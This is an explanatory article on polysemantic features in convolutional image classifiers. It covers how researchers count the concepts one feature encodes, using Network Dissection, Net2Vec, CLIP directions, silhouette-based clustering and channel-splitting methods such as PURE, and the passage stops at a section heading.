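# Polysemanticity in convolutional network features: how many concepts one feature encodes and how to measure it

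## What a feature in an image classifier is, and what it means for it to hold several concepts

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, such as dog breeds or car models. It contains thousands of internal units, which researchers call features. Each feature outputs a number, its activation, that rises when some visual pattern appears in the picture. One way to explain the network is to describe what each feature detects, such as wheels or floppy ears. This is harder when a feature responds to several unrelated kinds of visual content, or concepts. Researchers call such a feature polysemantic, and they call a feature monosemantic if it responds to only one concept.

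A well-documented case is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), a classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The unit, number 55 in layer mixed4e, fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. To find out what activates a unit like this, researchers can search a dataset for the images that activate it most strongly, or they can start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to maximize the activation, a technique called feature visualization. Everything in a picture made this way is there because it raised the activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that such pictures for 4e:55 contain cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and concludes that no subtle trait common to cats and cars explains the unit.

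Olah and colleagues list three concepts for this unit: cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. An earlier article, *Feature Visualization* (2017), describes the same unit as responding to cats, foxes and cars. If cat legs count as part of the concept "cat", the first list has only two concepts. So even this unit has no agreed count, and the averages in later studies range from about two concepts per feature to thirteen.

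### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across this grid. Each filter is a block of weights, often three positions wide and three high. At each place, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. An operation called ReLU then usually sets negative sums to zero. The result is a new grid that maps how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. A layer with 256 filters produces 256 such maps, called channels.

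The filters of the next layer run over all these channels at once, so they can combine simple patterns into more complex ones. Olah and colleagues traced InceptionV1's curve detectors back to earlier detectors of lines and simpler curves, and one of its car detectors back to detectors of wheels in the lower part of the filter's window and car windows in the upper part. Strictly, a neuron is one channel at one position in its map, but many authors use "neuron" and "channel" interchangeably because the same filter produces every position.

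Most of the experiments on counting concepts use a ResNet, a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. ResNet-50, the usual choice, first shrinks a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to maps of 56 by 56 and then passes it through four stages, which programmers call layer1 to layer4:

| Stage | Blocks | Channels at the end | Size of each map |
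|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 |
| layer2 | 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 |
| layer3 | 6 | 1,024 | 14 × 14 |
| layer4 | 3 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 |

Later stages of the network have coarser maps and more channels. A single position in layer4 draws on a large part of the photograph, so features there tend to correspond to objects and their parts, while features in the early stages tend to correspond to edges and textures.

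After layer4 the network averages the 49 numbers in each map. This step, global average pooling, throws away where a pattern appeared and keeps how much of it there was. It leaves a vector of 2,048 numbers, one per channel. The final layer turns the vector into class scores. For each class $y$ it holds one weight per feature, and the score is a weighted sum:

$$z_y = \sum_d w_{y,d}\, f_d + b_y$$

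Here $f_d$ is the pooled activation of feature $d$, $w_{y,d}$ is its weight for class $y$, and $b_y$ is a constant. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the final layer has about two million weights, and practically every feature has some effect on every class. A feature that fires for both cats and cars may therefore raise the sports car score when the photograph shows a cat, and the other features have to cancel the error.

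Some classifiers use far fewer features per class in their final layer. The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) typically describes each class by at most five features, with weights of either 0 or 1. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent attempt to count concepts, starts from QPM because QPM's features feed the class scores so directly that one can split a feature in two and see how the predictions change.

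### OR, AND, and several views of one thing

The images that activate a feature most strongly may show two kinds of content even if the feature is not polysemantic. The car detector in InceptionV1 combines wheels and windows, in the right arrangement, into evidence for a single object. An idealised feature of this kind needs wheels AND windows, and would not respond to a wheel alone. The polysemantic unit 4e:55 instead responds to a cat's face OR a car, and either is enough on its own.

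Norrenbrock and colleagues build this reading into their method. They treat a feature with a set of concepts $\mathcal{C}$ as roughly following

$$f \propto \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} P(c \mid X)$$

so that the activation tracks whichever of its concepts the image $X$ most probably contains. That simplification suits QPM, whose features behave almost like switches, on for some images and off for the rest. It suits a feature with a wide spread of moderate activations less well. Real units can also mix the two forms. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe units by searching for whole logical formulas over a list of labelled concepts.

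An OR is not enough to make a feature polysemantic, because a good detector of one thing has to respond to its many forms. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied this in the output units of a network modelled on AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. The "grocery store" unit responds to rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and the front of the building seen from the car park. The "bell pepper" unit responds to red, yellow and green peppers. Nguyen and colleagues call these varieties facets, and a unit can have many facets of a single concept. They found the facets by grouping each class's training images into ten clusters, a number they chose themselves.

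A unit's wiring also doesn't show whether it is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other, and then merges them in units that respond to both. Mechanically, such a unit is an OR of two separate detectors, but nobody would call it polysemantic, because the two cases are related. In their glossary, polysemantic features are a special case of multifaceted ones, distinguished only by the word "unrelated".

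It is sometimes hard to tell from examples whether two things are unrelated. One InceptionV1 unit in *Feature Visualization* responds mostly to fur texture, though it looks at first like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The images that excite it also include a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur. A person who read only the labels "dog" and "spoon" would have counted two concepts.

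Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. A feature must respond strongly to two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must also affect the network's behaviour towards both. They wrote the definition with language models in mind, but it also applies to image classifiers. If a feature responded to car fronts but had no effect on any car class, car fronts would not count as one of its concepts. Most counts of concepts per feature in image classifiers are based only on responses.

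### Superposition and other explanations

Superposition is a hypothesis about the cause of the polysemanticity observed in features. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has features by giving the concepts overlapping directions in activation space, where each feature is an axis and each image is a point.

Suppose a network has two features but needs to represent three concepts. It could represent a car as (1, 0), a dog as (0, 1) and a clock as (0.7, 0.7). Each feature then responds to two concepts, the first to cars and clocks and the second to dogs and clocks. The network can't distinguish a clock from a faint car next to a faint dog, each at strength 0.7, because both give (0.7, 0.7). This causes few errors if cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph.

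Olah and colleagues saw something similar in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. They take this as a sign that the mixing frees units for other work, since the network had already separated cars from dogs before combining them. A space with $n$ axes has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$, which leaves plenty of room for such mixing. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, model the competition between concepts for neurons mathematically. In their model, the concepts that most reduce the network's error have largely dedicated neurons, and less useful concepts share neurons.

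Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, although superposition implies polysemantic neurons. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in whose work polysemantic neurons formed even though there were enough neurons for every concept. Noise during training can cause this, as can L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes a network's numbers towards zero. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) mentions, alongside superposition, the possibility that the network's concepts do not line up with its channels. For example, two concepts might lie along the two diagonals of a space with two features, so that the first feature fires for both even though there are as many features as concepts.

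QPM's final layer can read each feature only along that feature's own axis, with a weight of 0 or 1. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, this rules out superposition among the final features. The features are still mixed, because each has to serve many classes. Sometimes a feature may only seem mixed to the observer, because it can track one coherent pattern that people have no name for, which makes its top images look unrelated.

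### The problem of grain

The number of concepts a feature holds depends on how finely we choose to divide concepts. A feature that fires for cats and dogs holds one concept if the concept is "mammal", two if concepts are species, and dozens if they are breeds, even though its activations are the same in every case.

Researchers differ on what counts as one concept. Hesse and colleagues count one concept, and so no polysemanticity, when a channel matters to several dog breeds because of something the breeds share. Norrenbrock and colleagues worry about merging concepts that the classifier keeps separate. Because black and brown are close in meaning, a method that works with words could label both "dark" and report a single concept, even though the classifier may treat them as quite different things that happen to share a feature. They also point out that in a QPM for ImageNet, a feature has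 to contribute to about a hundred classes on average. No person could name one concept equally important to all hundred, so the feature would look polysemantic to people whatever it was doing.

The share of units judged polysemantic also depends on the range of activations studied. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of units polysemantic based on the images that excite each unit most. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also covered weaker activations, using a manual check of 128 randomly chosen units, and put the share at about 85%. Only about 15% of the units fired for related concepts at every level. Weak activations are a doubtful guide to a unit's function, because the best-fitting labels at the lowest levels were often unions of colours such as black, blue or grey. The two figures cover different ranges of activation, so I would not treat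 the 85% as the true figure and the 31% as a mistake.

### Three yardsticks

If a feature's activations do not determine how finely to divide its concepts, another criterion is needed. The studies have used human labels or words, the outputs of a second network, and the classifier's own states or predictions.

Labels make the results understandable to people. Mu and Andreas compare a unit's activity with a list of concepts that have annotated images. Other researchers use the dataset's class names or free-form descriptions. However, this method can only find concepts that are on the list or have a name, and there is good reason to think that networks also use patterns that people do not. Barez and colleagues therefore define a concept as a distinct and reusable unit of information, whether or not anyone can describe it.

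A second network can replace a person in judging which image patches are similar. Researchers usually use CLIP, which was trained on images together with text, or DINO, which was trained on images without labels. Such a network turns each patch into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for patches with similar content. Researchers collect the patches that activate a feature most strongly, embed them and check whether the embeddings form separate groups. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) does this with CLIP for channels in layer3 and layer4 of ResNet-50. The groups aren't limited to a predefined list of concepts, but they depend on which patches CLIP embeds similarly. If CLIP gives very different embeddings to patches that the classifier processes in the same way, the method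 overcounts the classifier's concepts.

The classifier itself can also serve as the measure. Hesse and colleagues compare which channels in the preceding layer drive a given channel for images of two different classes. If the drivers differ, they infer two concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues group images by the pattern of active units inside the network, split the feature accordingly and test whether the classifier then makes better predictions. They measure this by how few candidate classes it must list to include the right one at a chosen rate. By this test, black and brown are two concepts if the model predicts better with the feature split. This approach comes closest to measuring what the network itself distinguishes, but a split that helps prediction may follow a boundary between classes and correspond to nothing a person could see.

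Several teams use more than one of these measures together. *PURE* (Dreyer et al., 2024) splits neurons according to the circuits that drive them, which is evidence from inside the classifier, and then uses CLIP to check whether the resulting parts look more uniform. Gupta and Kumar combine CLIP similarity, class labels and words into one score.

### Clusters and the silhouette score

Most of these methods end by representing each image or patch as a point and looking for clusters among the points. The best-known procedure, k-means, needs the number of clusters $k$ in advance. It places $k$ centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Because k-means returns $k$ clusters even when the data don't contain $k$ distinct groups, researchers need a measure of how good a grouping is to choose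 $k$. A common one is the silhouette score.

For a single point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The value is near 1 when the point is close to its own group and far from the nearest other group, near 0 when it is on the border between them, and negative when it seems to belong to the other group. The score for the whole grouping is the average value over all points.

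Suppose six patches activate a feature and, for simplicity, each embedding is a single number. Two cat faces lie at 1 and 2, two fox faces at 4 and 5, and two car fronts at 14 and 15. With two clusters, animals and cars, the cat at 1 has an average distance of 2.67 to the other animals and 13.5 to the cars, so its silhouette value is (13.5 − 2.67) / 13.5, or 0.80. The average over all six patches is 0.83. With three clusters, the same cat is at distance 1 from the other cat and an average of 3.5 from the foxes, which are now the nearest other cluster, so its value drops to 0.71. The average over all six patches falls to 0.74, so by this measure the feature holds two concepts rather than three.

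If the embeddings come from a different network that places the foxes at 8 and 9, and everything else stays the same, three clusters score 0.84 and the best division into two scores 0.65. The count rises from two to three, even though the feature and the six patches have not changed.

Another limitation of the silhouette score is that it needs at least two clusters, because $b$ is undefined without a neighbouring cluster, so it cannot by itself show that a feature encodes only one concept. A positive score also does not prove that there is a gap in the data. Six points spaced evenly from 1 to 6 still score 0.51 when split in the middle. A researcher who wants to call a feature monosemantic therefore needs a further rule, such as a minimum score or a comparison with chance.

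### Why birds, cars and aircraft are harder

In a fine-grained dataset, all the classes are varieties of one kind of thing. CUB-2011 contains 200 bird species, Stanford Cars 196 car models, and FGVC-Aircraft 100 aircraft variants. ImageNet includes about a hundred dog breeds, but it also includes classes as different as digital clocks and cauliflowers. When those two share a feature, it is easy to see that they are unrelated.

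Such clear cases are rare among birds, because all birds have wings, bills and feathers, and a classifier tells them apart by details such as crown colour. If a feature fires for the pale wing of one gull and the pale breast of another, it could reasonably be said to hold one concept, pale plumage, or two. Describing the patches in words helps only readers who know ornithological terms. A general-purpose embedding may place all the bird patches close together, hiding a difference the classifier depends on. To get at least some cases with a known answer, Norrenbrock and colleagues merged the bird and car datasets into CUBCars. Birds and cars have almost nothing visual in common except colour, and cars of a single model come in many colours, so a feature used for both a bird class and a car class almost certainly holds at least two concepts.

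## Counting against a labelled list of concepts: Network Dissection, Net2Vec and CLIP

Merging birds with cars lets researchers spot a mixed feature without naming what it detects. The first large studies of channels, from 2017 onwards, instead started with a list of named concepts and checked every channel against every name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the list in *Network Dissection*. They wanted to compare how interpretable whole networks are and gave each channel only one label, but later studies used their scores as a simple way to count concepts per channel.

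### The Broden dataset

The list comes from Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), a collection of more than 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts of six types: scenes (street), objects (flower), parts (headboard), materials (metal), textures (swirly) and colours (pink). Most images have labels for individual pixels, so a car label marks exactly the area the car fills, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names.

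The five datasets used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels at once. If a source dataset labels a region of black fur "left front cat leg", Broden labels those pixels cat, leg and black. These overlaps do little harm when each channel receives only its best label, but they matter a great deal for counting a channel's labels.

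### Scoring the overlap

Network Dissection treats a channel as if it were a program for outlining one concept, and grades the outline. It runs all the Broden images through the classifier and records the channel's activation at every position. It then finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Next it enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image and keeps the places above the threshold. The result is a mask, $M_k(x)$, of where channel $k$ fires strongly in image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the area labelled with concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

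$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels that lie in both areas, and the denominator counts those that lie in at least one. A perfect match scores 1. Bau and colleagues called a channel a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

Suppose a channel's mask covers 1,000 pixels in total, and that 400 of them fall on cars. If cars cover 3,000 pixels in the dataset, the union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels and the IoU is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. The same channel might score as follows on three other labels:

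| Concept | Labelled pixels | Shared with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | 3,000 | 400 | 3,600 | 0.111 |
| wheel | 400 | 100 | 1,300 | 0.077 |
| cat | 4,000 | 250 | 4,750 | 0.053 |
| black | 20,000 | 500 | 20,500 | 0.024 |

At a threshold of 0.04, this channel has three concepts: car, wheel and cat. If the wheels are all on cars, most people would count two, car and cat. Raising the threshold to 0.06 also gives two, but they are car and wheel. At 0.10, the channel looks monosemantic.

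Half the pixels in the mask are black, but black scores lowest because so many pixels elsewhere in the dataset are black too. The fixed 0.5% cut limits how high common concepts can score. A colour that covers an eighth of all pixels cannot score much above 0.04, even if the channel fires only on that colour.

Scores in real networks are low. Sample units from a ResNet-152 on Bau and colleagues' project page score between about 0.09 and 0.29, and these are examples chosen for display. In the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, the best single label for each unit scored 0.059 on average, just above the 0.04 threshold. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls that threshold "surprisingly low" and objects that nobody explained the choice. Bau and colleagues reported that changing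 the threshold left the ranking of networks stable, which was enough for their purpose, but the number of concepts counted for each channel still changes with the threshold.

They also had raters look at the 15 images that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, and judge whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, conv1, they accepted 37% and 82%. Sometimes the two kinds of label described the same pattern differently. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, show one unit that people labelled "horizontal lines" and the algorithm labelled "crosswalk".

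### Counting every label above the line

Bau and colleagues knew that one unit could pass the threshold for several concepts. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, they found one unit that fired for horses and dogs, and another that fired for white ellipsoids and jets. They still kept only the top label for each unit, as did *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), which extended the list to 1,825 concepts.

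The number of concepts for a unit is the number of labels that pass the threshold. *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'*, by Fong and Vedaldi, gives scores for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Unit 1 of conv5 scores 0.165 for videos, 0.143 for bookcase, 0.116 for pantry, 0.076 for magazine, 0.048 for case and 0.047 for bulletin board, followed by lower scores for many kinds of bottles, shelves and boxes.

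| Threshold | Concepts counted for unit 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 12 |

These are minimum counts, because the list includes only concepts for which unit 1 was the best filter in its layer. They may still be too high as a measure of polysemanticity, because videos, bookcases, pantries and magazines all tend to appear as rows of upright things on shelves, and the unit may well detect only that pattern.

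### Net2Vec: one filter or many

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) doubted that single filters (their term for channels) were the right place to look for concepts. They first argued that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the number of concepts a network may need to make sense of a complex scene, so it must represent at least some concepts by combinations of channels. AlexNet's conv5, for example, has 256 channels, while Broden has 1,197 concepts.

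The argument is plausible, but we can't infer how many concepts a network uses from the length of a list of labels. For example, the best filter for "bird feeder" in AlexNet's conv5 was unit 1, which scored 0.0000 for that label on held-out test images. AlexNet may not represent bird feeders in a way that a single filter would reveal, or there may have been too few images with that label to tell.

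Fong and Vedaldi therefore ran a test. For each of the 682 concepts with pixel labels, they picked the single filter that outlined it best. They also trained a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer to outline the same concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

$A_k(x)$ is the activation map of filter $k$ and $T_k$ is its 0.5% threshold, so each filter contributes its weight $w_k$ wherever its activation exceeds $T_k$. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the predicted region for the concept is everywhere that number exceeds one half. Net2Vec also makes a similar comparison for deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image.

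The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. On the whole-image task, the conv5 figure was 88.1%. A combination can always match a single filter by setting the other weights to zero, so it should never do worse. Fong and Vedaldi traced most of the cases where it did to concepts with very few examples or very small objects, for which the training went badly. The size of the gain is therefore better evidence than these percentages. In the networks trained on labelled images, combinations scored on average two to four times as high as single filters. Outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

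None of the 26 images that most strongly activated conv5's best filter for trains contained a train, which weakens the case for naming a filter after its best label.

So a concept usually needs several filters. The evidence is less clear on whether one filter serves several concepts, which is what a count of polysemanticity has to measure. For each filter, Fong and Vedaldi counted the concepts for which it was the best filter. In the outlining task, about 15% of conv1's filters were the best for 20 or more concepts, while many filters in the later layers were the best for none.

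Every concept has a best filter, even if the match is poor, so the average number of concepts per filter is 682/64, or 10.7, in conv1 and 682/256, or 2.7, in conv5. An untrained network of the same size would give the same averages. High counts for individual filters can also mislead. One conv1 filter was the best for 44 concepts, but only six of them scored above 0.04, including red, taillight and big top. A first-layer filter that responds to red would produce such a list.

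A stricter cut gives a more useful result. Thirteen of the 256 filters in conv5 scored above 0.15 for more than one concept, on both the training and the test images. Together they account for 40 matches, or about three concepts each. Many of these are near-synonyms or close relatives:

- Unit 111 matches screen, TV monitor, monitor and silver screen.
- Unit 114 matches dotted and polka-dotted.
- Unit 206 matches aqueduct and viaduct.
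- Unit 66 matches horse, sheep and cow, and Fong and Vedaldi think it detects the torso of a farm animal.
- Unit 55 matches washer and tunnel.

Only the last example combines two things that most people would call unrelated, and even there, a washing machine's door and a tunnel's mouth are both round, dark openings. The average of three mostly counts words rather than distinct concepts. Few of the thirteen filters are polysemantic in the way that a unit that responds to both cats and cars is.

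### Concepts per direction in CLIP

The best-known averages from a labelled list came later, in *Interpreting CLIP* by Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023). They counted concepts while investigating why CLIP models cope well with unusual images. They studied CLIP itself, whereas other researchers use it as a measuring tool.

Their unit is a direction in activation space. CLIP can classify images without further training: its text half turns each class name into a list of numbers, and these lists become the weights of a final layer, $W$. Crabbé and colleagues broke this matrix down by singular value decomposition:

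$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each right singular vector $v_i$ is a direction in the space of features that the final layer takes as input. The vector $u_i$ gives that direction's effect on the class scores, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. An image's value along $v_i$ is a weighted sum of all these features, so one direction generally mixes many of them.

For each Broden concept they took equal numbers of images with and without it, and ranked the images by their value along the direction. They graded the ranking by average precision, which is 1 when every image with the concept comes first and about 0.5 when the order is random. A direction encodes a concept, by their rule, if its average precision is at least 0.9. The last step was to average the number of concepts over all directions. Some of the results were:

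| Network | Training data | Concepts per direction |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 3.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CC-12M | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC-15M | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Captions, titles only | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Captions, titles, descriptions and tags | 4.5 |
| ResNet-101 | OpenAI | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 14.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 16.0 |

The ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, so it has no convolutional channels like those of a ResNet. Among the ResNet-50 models alone, the average ranges from 3.0 to 10.5. Adding descriptions and tags to the titles in ImageNet-Captions lowered it from 10.5 to 4.5, so the text paired with the training images can matter as much as the choice of images.

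None of these figures is a number of concepts per channel, and there is evidence that a network's count along one set of axes is a poor guide to its count along another. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's conv5, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. The layer held the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Singular vectors are not random directions, so they may behave differently.

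The test also ignores where in the image a concept appears. A direction that responds to beds will also rank bedrooms, pillows and headboards highly, because they appear in the same photographs. Fong and Vedaldi had seen this effect in AlexNet. The weights they learned for outlining dogs were most similar to those for cats and horses, but the weights for detecting dogs anywhere in an image were most similar to those for muzzles and paws.

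Crabbé and colleagues inferred from the high averages that CLIP models are highly polysemantic, reasoning that Broden contains no duplicate concepts. Their own results cast doubt on this claim about Broden. In the OpenAI ResNet-101, the two best concepts for the most important direction are "moon bounce" and "inflatable bounce game", two names for a bouncy castle, each with an average precision of 0.99. In another model, "pantry" appears twice in the top three, once as a scene and once as an object. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute numbers, since Crabbé and colleagues found their conclusions held at thresholds of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.95.

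### Missing labels and overlapping labels

With a fixed list of concepts, two laboratories that apply the same thresholds to the same network should get the same count, and neither has to choose a number of clusters or judge images by eye. The method is also easy to repeat on dozens of networks, which let Bau and colleagues show that scene classifiers contain more object detectors than networks trained on ImageNet.

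However, the list has wide gaps. *Shape or Texture* (2021) notes that Broden has no shape concepts. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". After looking at the images, they concluded that the unit detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

A missing label can thus raise the count as well as lower it, because several wrong labels stand in for the right one. In Mu and Andreas's sample of 128 units, 28 had formulas whose words looked unrelated although the images shared a visual pattern. Counting the words would have added these units to the 31% that Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic.

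La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, still use Broden as their hardest case because Broden's labels overlap so often. The usual search builds a formula one concept at a time and keeps only the few best candidates at each step. Their search is guaranteed to find the best formula, and its result differed from the usual one for 9% of units in a ResNet-18 and 39% in a DenseNet. In the ResNet units where the two differed, the average score rose only from 0.073 to 0.077, but the wording often changed, which shows that very different descriptions can fit a unit almost equally well.

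Later methods describe channels in free text, so they are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. A fixed vocabulary severely limits the analysis of fine-grained classifiers. For example, Broden's labels for birds include bird, duck, hen, wing and beak, which are far too coarse for the species in CUB-2011.

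## Splitting one channel in two: digital clocks and cauliflowers in ResNet-50

Researchers don't need a list of named concepts if they look at what the rest of the network does when a channel fires. If one channel responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, the network presumably activates it in a different way for each, and the activations of other channels should show the difference. In 2025 Hesse and colleagues used this idea to replace such a channel in ResNet-50 with two. Their method builds on two earlier attempts to group the images that excite a channel.

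### Grouping images by the state of the whole layer

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1 that was also trained on ImageNet. They ran 130 images from each ImageNet class through the network and recorded the activations in Mixed 7b, a layer near the end with 2,048 channels. They then used global average pooling to reduce each image's activations to a vector of 2,048 numbers, one per channel. They call each pooled channel a neuron.

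For a given neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most. These images all produce a high value on that neuron, but they can differ on the other 2,047 in the layer. Neuron 5, for example, responds most to peacocks and vans, which have quite different effects on the rest of the layer.

To find such groups, O'Mahony and colleagues used agglomerative clustering, which starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest two are further apart than a cut-off chosen by the researcher, in this case 15. They then ran k-means with the resulting number of groups, removed outliers and dropped any group with fewer than five images. The average vector of each remaining group, scaled to length one, is a "concept vector", a direction in activation space that points towards one kind of image.

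Neuron 27 split into toilet paper rolls and the faces of one breed of dog, and neuron 35 into apples and sports scenes. Neuron 35 also had a third group, three pictures dominated by a net-like pattern, which was too small to keep. Neuron 16, which responds to elliptical shapes of many kinds, did not split. O'Mahony and colleagues report that most of the neurons they analysed in this layer showed some polysemanticity, but they don't give a percentage or say how many neurons they analysed.

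They tested the groups on eight people, three of them experts in the field. The participants correctly identified the image that belonged to a different concept vector every time. They also agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time; the one person who disagreed preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". So the images in a group look alike to people, but this doesn't show that the number of groups is right, because needlessly dividing apples into red and green ones would pass the same test.

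Neuron 1 shows how much the number depends on the cut-off. It responds to underwater scenes, some of which contain scuba divers. With a cut-off between about 14 and 17, the divers form one cluster and general underwater scenes, such as coral, form another. Above 17 the two merge. The apples and sports scenes of neuron 35 hold out longer, but they merge too once the cut-off passes about 28:

| Cut-off | Clusters for neuron 1 | Clusters for neuron 35 |
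|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 3 (one too small to keep) |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 1 | 1 |

Over these two neurons, the average number of concepts is 2 at the first setting, 1.5 at the second and 1 at the third. O'Mahony and colleagues see the adjustable cut-off as an advantage because it lets users decide how finely to divide concepts, and they acknowledge that the two concepts in neuron 1 are not entirely different. But their finding about the majority of neurons holds for a cut-off of 15, which they tuned to suit the layer. At 20, neuron 1 would no longer count as polysemantic.

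### Grouping images by what drives the neuron

The activations of a whole layer reflect everything in the photograph, including things unrelated to the neuron being studied. Dreyer and colleagues, who developed PURE, give the example of a ResNet neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the activations of other neurons. Two images can therefore be far apart in the layer's activation space even though the neuron responds to the same thing in both.

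PURE therefore looks only at the part of the preceding layer's activity that feeds the neuron. For each image it computes how much every earlier neuron $i$ contributed to the activation of neuron $k$:

$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

$A_i$ is the activation of the earlier neuron, and the derivative, which gives the strength of the connection, is the rate at which $A_k$ changes with $A_i$. An earlier neuron with an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1.5. If its activation is zero, it contributes nothing, however strong the connection.

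Dreyer and colleagues assume that each concept reaches the neuron through its own circuit, a set of earlier neurons and the connections between them. If so, the earlier neurons' contributions should fall into separate clusters. They computed these contributions for the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in the penultimate layer of three ImageNet networks (ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), then used k-means to divide the images into two clusters. They assign a new image to the cluster with the nearest centre. This splits the neuron into two "virtual" neurons without changing the network. In ResNet-50, the method separated printed letters from orcas in neuron 1381, and badgers from the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs in neuron 915.

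To evaluate the splits, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and embedded the crops with CLIP. In a good split, crops from the same cluster should lie close together and crops from different clusters far apart. By this measure, PURE did better than clustering the activations of the whole layer, as O'Mahony and colleagues had done. It came close to clustering the crops with DINOv2, which Dreyer and colleagues treat as an ideal visual separation. PURE also beat activation clustering with three, four or five clusters, and in all three networks.

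CLIP is a questionable standard in some of these cases. Neuron 271 of ResNet-50 seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, but the contributions from the preceding layer are much the same for both. A method that matched CLIP more closely here would describe the neuron less accurately. PURE can also split a neuron poorly when many of its top images belong to one class, such as lacewings, because their contributions can be so similar that k-means puts them in one cluster and everything else in the other.

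PURE cannot count concepts, because Dreyer and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at two. K-means therefore returned two clusters even for neurons that seem to detect only chains or only seashores, and for neurons 141 and 1177, which appear to respond to three kinds of content.

The CLIP distances give a rough idea of how common polysemanticity is. Dreyer and colleagues clustered the crops by their CLIP embeddings and found a large gap between the two clusters for a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons. When they used more clusters, the distance between clusters often shrank, which they take as a sign that most neurons are fairly monosemantic. O'Mahony and colleagues had reported the opposite for Inception-v3. The two networks may differ, but the studies also used different standards for polysemanticity. A neuron like the one for underwater scenes counts as polysemantic if the standard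 is that its images split at a cut-off of 15, but might not if CLIP has to place them far apart.

### Channel 1660

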